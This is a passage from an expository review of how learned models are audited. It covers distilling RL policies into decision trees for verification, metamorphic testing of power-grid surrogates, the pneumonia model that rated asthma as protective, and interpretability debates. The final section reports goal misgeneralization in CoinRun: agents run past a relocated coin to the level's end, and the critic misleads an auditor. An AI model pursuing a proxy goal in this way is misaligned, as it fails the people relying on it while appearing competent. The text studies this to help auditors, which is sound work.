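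Despite these disagreements, the tree kept the grid running to the end in 59 of 100 simulated episodes of up to three weeks each, compared with 37 for the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network's training was incomplete and that its choices were partly random, while the tree always makes the same choice in the same state. They also trained a random forest, a collection of 100 trees that vote. It matched the network's first choice in only 63.3% of states and also completed 59 episodes.

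Dmitruka and Freivalds measured which inputs mattered and found that the network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree relied mainly on how the equipment was connected. They warn that such measurements are unreliable when inputs are correlated, but an auditor who read the tree to learn what the network responds to would probably have got the wrong answer.

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) attempted a formal proof for simulated drones that exchange messages while they capture three targets on a 20-by-20 grid. They copied each drone's network into a tree with about 1,800 internal nodes at a depth of 15, or about 4,200 at a depth of 20. With five drones and a depth of 15, the trees' fidelity to the networks was 97.9%, up from 78.2% before they added hand-designed inputs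 such as the distance to the nearest target.

Farooq and Iqbal translated the trees into the input language of PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in a random process. The drones met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety. The probability of a collision during an episode was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. One requirement the drones missed was to have at least a 50% probability of capturing all three targets within 200 steps. Their probability was 43.8%.

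These results are for an approximation of the trees. At each leaf, the PRISM model uses the tree's action most of the time and a random one otherwise, to allow for the leaf's errors. It represents neighbouring drones with statistics from earlier simulations. Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that its probabilities are upper limits.

A result about the tree can be carried over to the network with a formula that doesn't assume independence. If the tree and the network disagree on a share ε of decisions, the chance of at least one disagreement in an episode of H decisions is at most H × ε. The network's collision probability is therefore at most the tree's plus H × ε. With 200 decisions and a disagreement rate of 2.1%, H × ε is 4.2, which makes the limit useless because no probability exceeds 1. The network's limit would stay below 1% only if the two disagreed no more than about once in 28,600 decisions.

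Farooq and Iqbal simulated the original networks for 10,000 episodes. The drones collided in 0.2% of them, close to the 0.3% calculated from the trees. They captured all three targets in 48.2% of episodes, compared with 43.8% for the trees. The difference may be larger for captures because 68% of the disagreements between the networks and the trees occurred where drones were crowded together and only 7% where a drone was within two cells of another. The simulations are good evidence that the networks rarely collide from the random starting positions in the test, but an auditor could have sampled the networks this way without any trees.

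The gap disappears if the operator deploys the tree and retires the network. The proof then concerns the rule that makes the decisions, and the network becomes part of the tree's derivation, which the auditor can ignore. For the simplified Pong, an auditor could approve the repaired tree without seeing the network. The proof still depends on the model of the environment, as the ACAS Xu results depended on a model of how aircraft move. The tree also has to be good enough to use. In one of Dmitruka and Freivalds's episodes, their tree briefly pushed a line to more than 120% of its limit, and they recommend independent safety checks before any real deployment.

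### Similar rules and different behaviour

Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, tested whether networks that yield much the same extracted rules also behave similarly, and found that they can behave differently. Similar rules are therefore not enough to show that a new network will behave like one that has already passed an audit.

Liu trained eight networks on cart-pole, each from a different random start. Liu divided each of the four quantities that describe the state of the cart and pole into four ranges, which gives 256 cells. A rule has the form "in this cell, push left". Liu accepted a rule if a network had chosen that action in the cell at least eight times and in at least 70% of its visits. Liu then measured the Jaccard overlap between each pair of networks' rule sets, which is the number of rules in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. It averaged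 0.56 over the 28 pairs.

Liu then took one pair of networks, whose overlap was 0.58, and compared their actions in 10,000 new states. The two networks took the same action in 51.4% of them, about what chance would produce with only two possible actions. Predicting that each network always takes its more frequent action would have been right 51.3% of the time. Yet the two sets of rules had 77 cells in common and assigned the same action in every one.

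The coarse grid may be partly responsible, because two networks can favour the same action in a cell overall and still differ in many of the states inside it. The networks also visit different states. In 5,000 states from one network's runs, the other network chose one action in 4,994, while the first split its choices almost evenly.

Liu concludes that auditability consists of at least six separate properties, which the paper calls predicates, and that satisfying one is no evidence of satisfying another. Some of these properties concern a policy that Liu assembled from the rules of all eight networks.

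| Predicate | What the auditor checks | Result for cart-pole | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | The log matches what was executed | Every recorded step replayed exactly | Why the agent acted as it did |
| Lossless coding | The compressed log can be restored exactly | Exact, but larger than with ordinary compression | An explanation of the policy |
| Rule coverage | How often some rule applies | 98.3% of the assembled policy's decisions | That the rules are correct |
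| Behavioural agreement | How often two agents choose the same action in fresh states | 51.4% | That the agents share an underlying policy |
| Composition quality | How well the assembled policy performs | 206 points, against 500 for the best single networks | That it resolves conflicts between rules in the best way |
| Value-model reliability | Whether estimates of future reward hold up on new data | A policy based on them scored 9 points | That such estimates can be used to combine policies |

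The paper has a single author, and its only control tasks are cart-pole and Acrobot, in which a controller swings up a two-part arm. The agreement figure comes from one pair of networks, so it shows that similar rules can go with different behaviour, but not how often. VIPER avoids the problem because it compares a tree's actions with the network's, state by state.

### Interpretable models from the start

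Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to making such decisions with a black box and explaining the model afterwards. Rudin argues that this is likely to perpetuate bad practice and can do great harm, and that people should design interpretable models instead. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model, and that high-stakes decisions probably never require a black box.

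The fidelity gap supports Rudin's argument. A tree that matches the network everywhere can replace it, but any other tree explains some decisions wrongly, and an auditor who has only the tree can't tell which ones. The power-grid tree matched most of the network's decisions and was still misleading about which inputs led to them.

The argument is weaker against a tree that replaces the network, because such a tree is an interpretable model, whatever its origin. A network can also help find such a tree. Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER on cart-pole with a method that trains a tree directly by reinforcement learning. After 200,000 practice runs, the direct method reached a reward of 104 out of 200, while VIPER's tree earned the full 200. The comparison covers only one older method on one task, but it suggests that training an interpretable policy from the start can be harder than copying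 a network's policy into a tree.

One reply to Rudin is that interpretable models perform worse. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied ten trained networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. The trees came close to the networks on most tasks, and the tree outscored the network 233 to 149 at landing a simulated spacecraft. But the trees lost about half the reward on two simulated robots that learn to run and walk (5,023 against 8,898 on HalfCheetah, and 1,815 against 3,917 on Walker2d). Ringer and Tokic think the limit on leaves is probably the cause. Bastani and colleagues lost only 4% on HalfCheetah with a much larger tree of 9,757 nodes, although they were copying a weaker network. These robots have little in common with the criminal-justice and healthcare decisions that Rudin discusses, so the losses don't show that interpretable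 models would do worse there.

The other objection is that nobody can read large trees. Farooq and Iqbal use their full trees for verification and suggest that human auditors read extracts of 8 to 15 nodes, made by tracing the paths to leaves where collisions are likely. Ringer and Tokic instead cut branches one batch at a time and keep a cut only if the reward stays high enough. In a second version of the spacecraft task, they reduced a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, and the average score fell from 237 to 206. They acknowledge that the number of leaves is only a rough measure of readability, since a larger tree with familiar inputs may be easier to follow than a smaller one.

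A tree's inputs are especially hard to interpret when the original policy works from images. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) copied policies for Atari games into trees and simpler formulas, and asked people to predict the agent's next action from the copy. Their trees test 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. A person can follow each test, but the numbers have no names, so finding out what they represent requires examining the network.

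## Power-grid networks tested by rewriting the same problem

Power-grid operators have to decide how much each generator should produce. The optimal power flow problem is to find the settings that meet demand at the lowest cost within physical limits. A simplified grid might have three nodes, which engineers call buses. Bus 1 has a generator that costs $20 per megawatt-hour, bus 2 has one that costs $40, and bus 3 has a demand of 100 megawatts (MW). One line runs from bus 1 to bus 3 and can carry at most 60 MW, and another runs from bus 2 to bus 3. The cheapest solution is 60 MW from bus 1 and 40 MW from bus 2, for $2,800 an hour.

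Real alternating-current grids are harder because the flow on each line depends on the voltages at its ends. A solution must give a voltage magnitude v and a voltage angle θ for every bus, and the power at each bus i must balance:

generation − demand = vᵢ Σₖ vₖ (Gᵢₖ cos θᵢₖ + Bᵢₖ sin θᵢₖ)

Here θᵢₖ is the difference in angle between buses i and k, and G and B describe the electrical properties of the lines. This equation is for active power, which delivers energy, and a similar one covers reactive power, which supports the voltage. Generators, voltages and lines also have limits.

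Solvers work towards the cheapest generator settings step by step. In *GridSFM*, Bhan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that Ipopt, a widely used solver, took 24 seconds on a Texas test grid and 83 seconds after demand rose by less than 10%. Their network, also called GridSFM, has 15 million parameters and predicts the settings directly. They report a cost error of 2.45% under new operating conditions on the grids used in training. An auditor could check every prediction by running the solver too, but then the network would save no time.

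### Tests that need no correct answer

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a method for testing programs whose answers are hard to check. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, runs the program again, and compares the two outputs. The expected connection between them is called a metamorphic relation. For a program that calculates sines, *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) gives the relation sin(x) = sin(π − x), which a tester can check without knowing either value. Chen and colleagues also discuss programs that find the shortest route, where a tester can't easily confirm that no other route is shorter. If every road runs both ways, the shortest distance must be the same in both directions, so a program that returns two different distances has an error.

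The same method works for the three-bus grid. Suppose a network returns 60, 40 and 0 MW for buses 1, 2 and 3. The auditor then renumbers the buses in the order old bus 3, old bus 1, old bus 2. The grid hasn't changed, so the network should now return 0, 60 and 40. If it returns 0, 52 and 48 instead, undoing the renumbering gives 52, 48 and 0, which differs from the first answer by 8 MW at buses 1 and 2. The auditor doesn't need to know the cheapest solution to see that the network's answer depends on the numbering.

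This grid has only one cheapest solution, so at least one of the two answers must be wrong by at least 4 MW at bus 1. Other grids may have several equally cheap solutions, and then two different answers can both be correct. Nair, Peng and Ravindran (2026) show in *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates* that, in general, if two answers differ by δ and the correct solutions differ from each other by at most D, at least one answer has an error of at least (δ − D)/2. This is because δ can't be larger than the sum of the two errors and D.

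### Thirteen ways to rewrite a grid

Peng and Nair (2026), in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, applied thirteen relations to 17 models. Two were trained models with public parameters, Microsoft's GridSFM-Open v1.1 and Argonne National Laboratory's LUMINA-2M. The other 15 had random, untrained parameters and were used to test particular designs. Eight relations change only how the data file describes the grid. The other five change the list of components but not the electrical behaviour, for example by splitting a generator into two halves, whose outputs the auditor then adds back together.

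A badly written transformation could change the problem itself, so Peng and Nair stated the conditions under which each relation holds. They also ran a solver on samples of original and rewritten cases to confirm that the lowest cost stayed the same. They used the solver here to check the tests, not the networks' answers.

A model failed a relation if its average discrepancy exceeded 10⁻⁶ for voltage magnitude, voltage angle, active power or reactive power. Power is in units of 100 MW, so the threshold for active power is 100 watts. All 17 models failed at least six relations, and 157 of the 221 model-relation pairs failed. With a threshold a thousand times looser, every model still failed at least four relations.

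The table shows the two trained models' discrepancies on the worst of five grids (14 to 4,661 buses), next to the largest value among three untrained copies of each model. All 17 models failed the relations marked with an asterisk. Each value is for the worst type of output, so the values can be compared with the threshold but not reliably with each other.

| Change to the description of the grid | GridSFM trained | GridSFM untrained | LUMINA trained | LUMINA untrained |
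|---|---|---|---|---|
| List generators or loads in another order | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Renumber the buses | 0.279 | 0.014 | Pass | Pass |
| Reorder the rows of a table of lines | 0.780 | 0.578 | Pass | Pass |
| Swap the two ends of a line | 0.326 | 0.037 | 0.299 | 0.009 |
| Describe a transformer from its other side | 0.104 | 0.014 | 0.033 | 0.0002 |
| Measure voltage angles from another bus* | 0.438 | 0.011 | 0.182 | 0.008 |
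| Rescale a voltage field that the problem doesn't use* | 0.397 | 0.023 | 0.513 | 0.078 |
| Reorder two unconnected grids and change their reference buses* | 0.675 | 0.268 | 0.124 | 0.008 |
| Split a load or generator in half* | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.00007 |
| Replace a line with two parallel halves | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.00007 |
| Add a second, unconnected grid | 0.680 | 0.160 | Pass | Pass |
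| Rewrite a load as a generator with fixed negative output* | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| Add a load or generator of zero* | 0.104 | 0.008 | 0.023 | 0.002 |

Some of these discrepancies would matter to an operator. In one case on the 14-bus grid, renumbering changed GridSFM's prediction of reactive power by 30 megavars. GridSFM is meant for larger grids, but Nair and colleagues found that renumbering also causes failures on grids with at least 500 buses. Reordering rows changed the cost of GridSFM's generator settings by a median of 23.4% of the solver's cost, and adding an unconnected grid changed it by 50.2%.

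The trained models and their untrained copies passed and failed the same relations. The failures therefore don't depend on what the models learned, and an auditor with a full record of the training would not have found their origin there. But training usually made the discrepancies larger, in 55 of 60 comparisons for GridSFM and 50 of 58 for LUMINA. The untrained networks can look consistent even though they are useless, because their outputs hardly vary.

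An extreme example is a network that always assigns 50 MW to every generator. It passes the renumbering test on the three-bus grid, and it would still pass if demand doubled, even though its answer would leave bus 3 short by 100 MW. Splitting a generator would expose this network, because the two halves would together produce 100 MW instead of 50, but many of the other tests would not. Where a problem has a single correct solution, consistency is necessary for correctness but not sufficient.

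An inconsistent network can also be quite accurate. Nair and colleagues tested POMO, a network that plans a round trip through a set of cities. With 100 cities, rotating or reflecting the map changed the length of the route it chose in 89.5% of cases, but its routes were on average only 0.348% longer than the shortest possible.

### Faults in the input features

To find the cause of GridSFM's failures, Peng and Nair replaced intermediate values from a renumbered case with the matching values from the original. On a 500-bus grid, this removed almost the entire discrepancy before the data reached the prediction network. The source was the features, quantities that the software calculates from the grid data and passes to the network. Peng and Nair identified four likely faults:

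- The software describes each bus by its electrical distance to up to 64 landmark buses, which it chooses partly by their numbers.
- A bug makes it count tables instead of lines when it combines lines and transformers, so it looks up some components in the wrong place.
- One feature records only whether an estimated power flow is positive or negative. If the flow is almost zero, a rounding error can change the sign.
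- The features that describe closed loops in the grid depend on the order of the rows in the data.

LUMINA fails for a different reason. It passes information along a line only in the direction stored in the file, so swapping the line's ends in the file changes its calculation.

Nair and colleagues later tested a repaired model, which Peng and Nair had not done. They found that GridSFM also used bus numbers to assign plus and minus signs to the lines in a loop, and that renumbering had flipped 13 of 25 signs in the 14-bus example. They corrected the features without changing the trained parameters. On all four grids they tested, the discrepancies from renumbering fell below the threshold, and sorting the rows into a fixed order eliminated the discrepancies from reordering. The model still failed ten of the thirteen relations.

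These repairs may have made the predictions less accurate. Nair and colleagues tested whether any type of error had grown by more than 10%, and could rule this out on only one of the four grids. A likely reason is that the parameters had adapted to the faulty features during training. After further training, the repaired model met the 10% limit in 46 of 48 comparisons with the original. Some of this improvement came from the extra training itself, since the repaired model did less well against an original given the same training.

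### Training on rewritten cases

Peng and Nair also tried data augmentation, which means adding altered examples to the training data. They trained four types of network on 2,000 cases from a 500-bus grid, once with the original cases and once with about half of them rewritten. With augmentation, the average error on rewritten test cases fell by 87.0%, 41.9% and 1.1% for three types and rose by 3.2% for the fourth.

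The 87.0% improvement is mostly an artefact of a change of processor between training and the audit, which augmentation made the network less sensitive to. That network uses features that have several equally valid values, and the software calculated different values on the graphics processor used in training than on the ordinary processor used in the audit. When Peng and Nair changed only the processor used for this calculation, the error of the network trained without augmentation rose from 0.0125 to 0.0885, while the error of the augmented network rose by 3%.

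Augmentation reduced the networks' dependence on how the grid was described, but did not remove it. The median discrepancy fell for all four types, by 16% to 71%, but was still 563 to 1,260 times the threshold. Some relations got worse, and results on grids of other sizes were mixed.

### What queries could find

An auditor can find these inconsistencies with black-box access by submitting both versions of a case and comparing the answers. The auditor must know the input format, the units and which output belongs to which device. Comparing trained with untrained networks also requires the code that defines the network. The auditors needed the trained parameters and the code that prepares the features to trace and repair the faults.

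Peng and Nair suggest that developers who keep their parameters secret run the tests internally and publish the results with a digital signature. A signature shows who published the results and that nobody has altered them since, but outsiders would still have to trust that the developer ran the tests properly.

Passing these tests on a sample of cases doesn't prove that a network is consistent, but an auditor with white-box access can sometimes prove it by showing that the network's design guarantees a relation for any parameters. For example, a network that adds up all the loads at a bus before using them gives the same output when one load is split into two halves.

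### Checking an answer against the physics

An auditor can also check whether a network's answer satisfies the power-balance equations and stays within the limits on generators, voltages and lines. This requires the grid data and the complete answer, but not the solver or its steps. On the three-bus grid, 55 MW from bus 1 and 40 MW from bus 2 would cost $2,700 an hour, less than 4% below the correct $2,800, but the answer is infeasible because bus 3 is short by 5 MW.

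None of the predictions that Peng and Nair evaluated was feasible. Nair and colleagues checked 7,140 predictions from trained and untrained networks, and each had an imbalance of more than 51 MW of active power, or the equivalent in reactive power, at one or more buses. This simple check rejected every prediction, so the rewritten cases were more useful for finding out what had gone wrong.

*Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour, 2026) tested GridSFM-Open on 500 scenarios for each of two synthetic grids, modelled on Texas and South Carolina. After further training on 100 solved Texas cases, the model's median cost was within 0.44% of the solver's. But the largest imbalance at any bus had a median of 89 MW, and 24.1% of the predictions overloaded at least one line, as did every prediction on the South Carolina grid. All predictions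 stayed within the voltage and generator limits.

Operators would therefore still need a solver, although they could start it from the network's prediction. After further training on 1,000 cases, starting from GridSFM's predictions made Ipopt 1.55 times as fast on the South Carolina grid and 1.12 times as fast on the Texas grid, though the Texas difference may be due to chance. Without further training, the predictions made Ipopt almost four times slower on the South Carolina grid. These times don't include the network's own calculation. Bhan and colleagues report a much larger benefit, with solver steps reduced by a factor of about 7.5 on a Texas grid, but they used a redesigned version of GridSFM and a different method of further training.

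A feasible answer may still cost more than necessary. Producing 50 MW at each generator meets every limit of the three-bus grid but costs $3,000 instead of $2,800. Knowing the steps of the solver, Ipopt, would not fully settle whether an answer is the cheapest, because Ipopt searches for a solution that small changes can't improve, and a cheaper one may exist elsewhere.

An auditor can calculate an upper limit on how much an answer overspends by solving an easier version of the problem with looser restrictions. Every solution to the original problem is also allowed in the easier one, so none can cost less than the easier problem's minimum. If that minimum were $2,750, the $3,000 answer could be at most $250 too expensive. Nair and colleagues calculated such minimums for real test grids. The solver's cost was within 0.016% of the easier problem's minimum on the 14-bus and 118-bus grids. The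 gap was about 0.2% to 2% on larger grids, where a tighter calculation would have taken too much computing.

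## A pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

An auditor can check each of a power-flow network's answers against the laws of physics. Auditors of medical models have to compare predicted risks of death with outcomes across many patients, because a single patient with a predicted risk of 6% either dies or survives, and neither outcome shows whether the prediction was right. In the 1990s, several pneumonia models did well in this comparison even though they contained a rule that would have endangered patients with asthma.

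### A project to find patients who could stay at home

The models came from a project at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University that aimed to reduce costs by identifying pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods, including a neural network, a program that learns if-then rules, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted findings. The team used the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia in 78 American hospitals. Each record lists 46 findings, such as age, asthma, blood tests and X-ray results. About 11% of the patients died. The team trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

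*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule-learning program. One of its rules predicts low risk if the patient is under 23 and the oxygen pressure in the blood is above 47.5. The project's doctors wanted about 99% of the patients labelled low-risk to survive, so the program counted a death in this group as a more serious error than a survivor labelled high-risk. When it counted such a death as 30 times as serious, it labelled 1,521 test patients low-risk, and 15 of them died, which met the target.

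*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a program from an earlier project that Caruana had also worked on. From one of the project's datasets, the program learned the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher. Doctors who used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that was keeping their death rate low.

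The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it for asthma, for example by retraining it without asthma patients, but they didn't know what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received especially intensive care, the network might recommend sending them home too. The team therefore chose logistic regression instead. That model also rated asthma as protective, but they could correct it by changing a single weight.

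It is unclear how much accuracy they gave up. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Caruana and colleagues report that the network scored 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but led by only about 0.02 on the 14,199 patients. On those patients, Cooper and colleagues compared the share of predicted survivors who had died, and found that all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. They estimated that establishing a difference between logistic regression and any of the others would take at least 27,000 patients.

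### Why the test did not expose the rule

Invented figures can show how such a rule passes a test on new patients. Suppose 6% of patients with asthma die with intensive care and 20% would die without it, while 11% of other patients die. In a test set of 10,000 patients, 500 have asthma. A model that predicts a 6% death rate for patients with asthma and 11% for everyone else predicts 30 deaths in the first group and 1,045 in the second. These match the deaths in the test set because the same hospitals treated these patients in the same way. A model that predicted 20% for patients with asthma would predict 100 deaths among them and look badly wrong.

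Suppose a hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%. All 500 patients with asthma go home, and 100 of them die, instead of 30 with the usual care. The test measured the risk of death for patients with asthma who received the usual care, but the decision depends on their risk without hospital care. This is called confounding by treatment because the data mix the effect of a condition with the effect of the care it leads to. Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would make the 6% estimate more precise, but it would still be the risk under the usual care.

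The project's researchers knew about the general problem. Cooper and colleagues state their assumption that a patient very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. They had data only on hospital patients and considered it unethical to test the assumption by sending patients home at random. Ambrosino and colleagues list the same limitation and planned to check their model on data that included patients treated at home. An auditor with only these documents would have known that nobody had tested the models for their intended use, but not that patients with asthma were in danger.

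### A prediction made of readable curves

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model, which gives each finding its own curve and adds up the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

Here p is the probability of death, β₀ is a baseline, and each curve f turns one finding x into a risk score. Each f can take any shape, unlike in logistic regression, where it must be a straight line. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If everything else about the patient is average, the total is −0.85 and the predicted risk is 30%.

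The software builds the curves from many small decision trees. It then searches for pairs of findings whose combined effect the separate curves don't capture, and adds a two-variable term for each of the most useful pairs. The final model had 46 single curves and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so a person can print and read all 56 terms.

This model had the highest AUC in the comparison, at 0.858. Without the pairs it scored 0.854, compared with 0.849 and 0.846 for two methods that combine many trees and 0.843 for logistic regression. The comparison doesn't include the old neural network, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) reports that the new model is as accurate as the best networks from the 1990s. On this dataset, at least, the team got a model they could read without giving up accuracy.

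The asthma curve again showed a lower risk. The curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did too, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, that these patients may get care earlier or more intensively, but call for further investigation before anyone removes the curves.

Other curves looked odd for different reasons. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The database stored both normal and missing values as zero, so 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. Predicted risk also jumped at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, through changes in activity or health insurance. They suggest that the second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or that it may not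 be real.

The model adds its terms together, so an expert can delete or redraw one without changing the others. But choosing the right value may be difficult. With the invented figures, the model scores patients with asthma about 0.66 below other patients, when it should score them 0.70 above. Deleting the asthma term raises their predicted risk from 6% to about 11%, still far below 20%. If hospitals had sent nearly every patient with asthma to intensive care, the data would contain almost nothing about these patients' risk without that care, and doctors would have to estimate the correction from other evidence.

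### Finding the rule and judging it

Reading the rules exposed the problem, but someone had to notice the asthma rule among many others. Cooper and colleagues report between 90 and 427 rules in each set. An auditor with black-box access to the neural network could also have found the pattern by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in each record and checking whether the predicted risk fell. Changing each of the 46 findings once in every record would take about 650,000 predictions, which is easy on a modern computer. However, changing one finding at a time would not reveal patterns that depend on several findings at once.

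Either method shows only that asthma lowers the predicted risk. To recognize that this is dangerous, the auditor has to know that asthma normally makes pneumonia worse and that hospitals had treated patients with asthma differently. This difference in treatment is part of how the rule was derived. Knowing about it changed the verdict on the rule from surprising but accurate to unsafe to use for sending patients home.

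Every step behind a prediction is visible in the additive model, but Caruana and colleagues still couldn't tell whether the chest-pain curve was a mistake. To find out, they would have needed to know how hospitals had treated patients with chest pain.

### The case for reliability without explanation

In a talk, Caruana (2017) argued that even a model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, is not safe to use unless a human expert can understand and edit it. Rudin likewise objects to black boxes in high-stakes decisions.

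Critics of this standard argue that medicine has never met it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. If careful testing is a better guide than explanation, rejecting a more accurate model because nobody can read it may lead to avoidable deaths. A readable model can also mislead its users, who may mistake its associations for causes.

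This view also applies to the asthma case. The prediction was correct for patients receiving the usual care, and a hospital could have used it to find patients who needed more than that. The mistake would be to use it for a different decision. On this view, the remedy is to restrict each model to the tasks it has been tested on, whether or not anyone can read its rules.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) develop a general version of this argument, called computational reliabilism. They argue that doctors are justified in believing a result if the process that produced it is reliable most of the time. Evidence of reliability includes tests against known answers and real data, checks that a result doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one model, a record of earlier successes and failures, and expert judgement. They add that a second program that explains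 the first may itself be opaque, so doctors need a reason to trust the explanation as well. This is a fair concern about surrogates, but it doesn't apply to the additive model, because its curves are the calculation itself.

Most of this evidence would have supported the asthma rule. The models predicted well on new patients, and the pattern appeared in the rule learner, in logistic regression and later in the additive model, so it didn't depend on one method. A new model has no record of successes and failures. That leaves expert judgement, and the experts could object only once somebody had shown them the rule or thought to ask about asthma. Durán and Jongsma allow for this. They write that their approach doesn't require transparency, but they also call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable.

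They also distinguish between believing a result and acting on it. A doctor may be justified in trusting a prediction and still have to decide with the patient what to do. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that they find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. The asthma rule shows how the distinction can matter, since the doctor would have been right to believe the 6% but wrong to send the patient home because of it.

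The strongest reply to Caruana is therefore that tests must match the intended use. Under that rule, none of the pneumonia models, readable or not, would have been used to decide who goes home until someone had tested it for that purpose. But an auditor can't tell whether a test matches the use without knowing which patients are in the data and how hospitals treated them. Both sides need to know this part of the derivation, though they disagree about whether anyone also has to read the model.

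### Whether a trial would have caught the error

Cooper and colleagues proposed a trial in which randomly chosen doctors would have access to the model and others would not. The model would count as useful if more patients stayed at home and the patients did at least as well.

If doctors always follow the model, the invented figures imply that the death rate among patients with asthma rises from 6% to 20%. Because these patients make up only 5% of the total, the overall death rate rises only from 10.75% to 11.45% if nothing else changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need about 32,000 patients in each group. If the researchers examined patients with asthma separately, they would need only about 90 of them in each group, or about 1,800 patients per group overall. This smaller trial would still involve about 12 additional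 deaths, and the researchers would have to choose asthma in advance or find it among many other possible subgroups.

The trial could also fail to reveal the error because doctors who know that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma may ignore the model and admit these patients anyway. The results would then show no harm, but the rule would remain in the model and could harm patients at another hospital that followed it more strictly.

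Results from one hospital may not hold at another. Durán and Jongsma point out that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Hospitals therefore have reason to keep checking a model after they start using it.

But these checks can mislead too, because the predictions affect patients' care. Suppose a hospital corrects the predicted risk for asthma to 20% and continues to send these patients to intensive care. Only 6% of them die, so the corrected model appears wrong, and retraining it on the new outcomes would bring the asthma rule back. If the hospital used the uncorrected model, it would discover the error only after 100 patients had died where the model predicted 30 deaths. Anyone who checks such a model in use needs to know each patient's treatment as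 well as the prediction and the outcome.

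## Game agents whose tests fit more than one rule

The pneumonia models passed their tests because hospitals had treated the test patients the same way as the training patients. An agent, meaning a policy that acts in an environment such as a game, can pass its tests for a similar reason. If two different rules earn the same score on every level the agent meets, a high score doesn't show which rule it follows. Games are convenient for studying this problem because researchers can change levels freely and a wrong guess harms nobody.

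### A coin that was always in the same place

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the right end. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and only the coin earns a reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels. Every level had a coin at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward. After training, the team moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

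Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. In a new environment, an agent keeps its skills but earns little reward because it acts as if it were pursuing a different goal. An agent that gets stuck or dies has a capability failure instead. To tell the two apart, the team compares how probable the agent's path is if it is heading for some goal with how probable the path is if the agent only reacts to what is in front of it. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the wrong place was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and otherwise moved at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so the team diagnosed the CoinRun agents by watching what they did.

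Counting coins could have misled an auditor into seeing partial success, because an agent collects many coins by accident on its way to the end. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. Langosco and colleagues used a similar comparison, with a coin that the agent could not see.

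When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it much more often, and more variety helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. Agents needed more variety in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach cheese in the top-right corner, then enlarged the region where the cheese could appear. The agents kept relying on its usual location until the region was quite large.

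The coin had always been next to a wall, so "go to the end" could mean either "head for the wall" or "keep moving right." The team made the wall passable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there.

The training method also produces a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. An auditor with white-box access who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

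### Eleven channels that track the cheese

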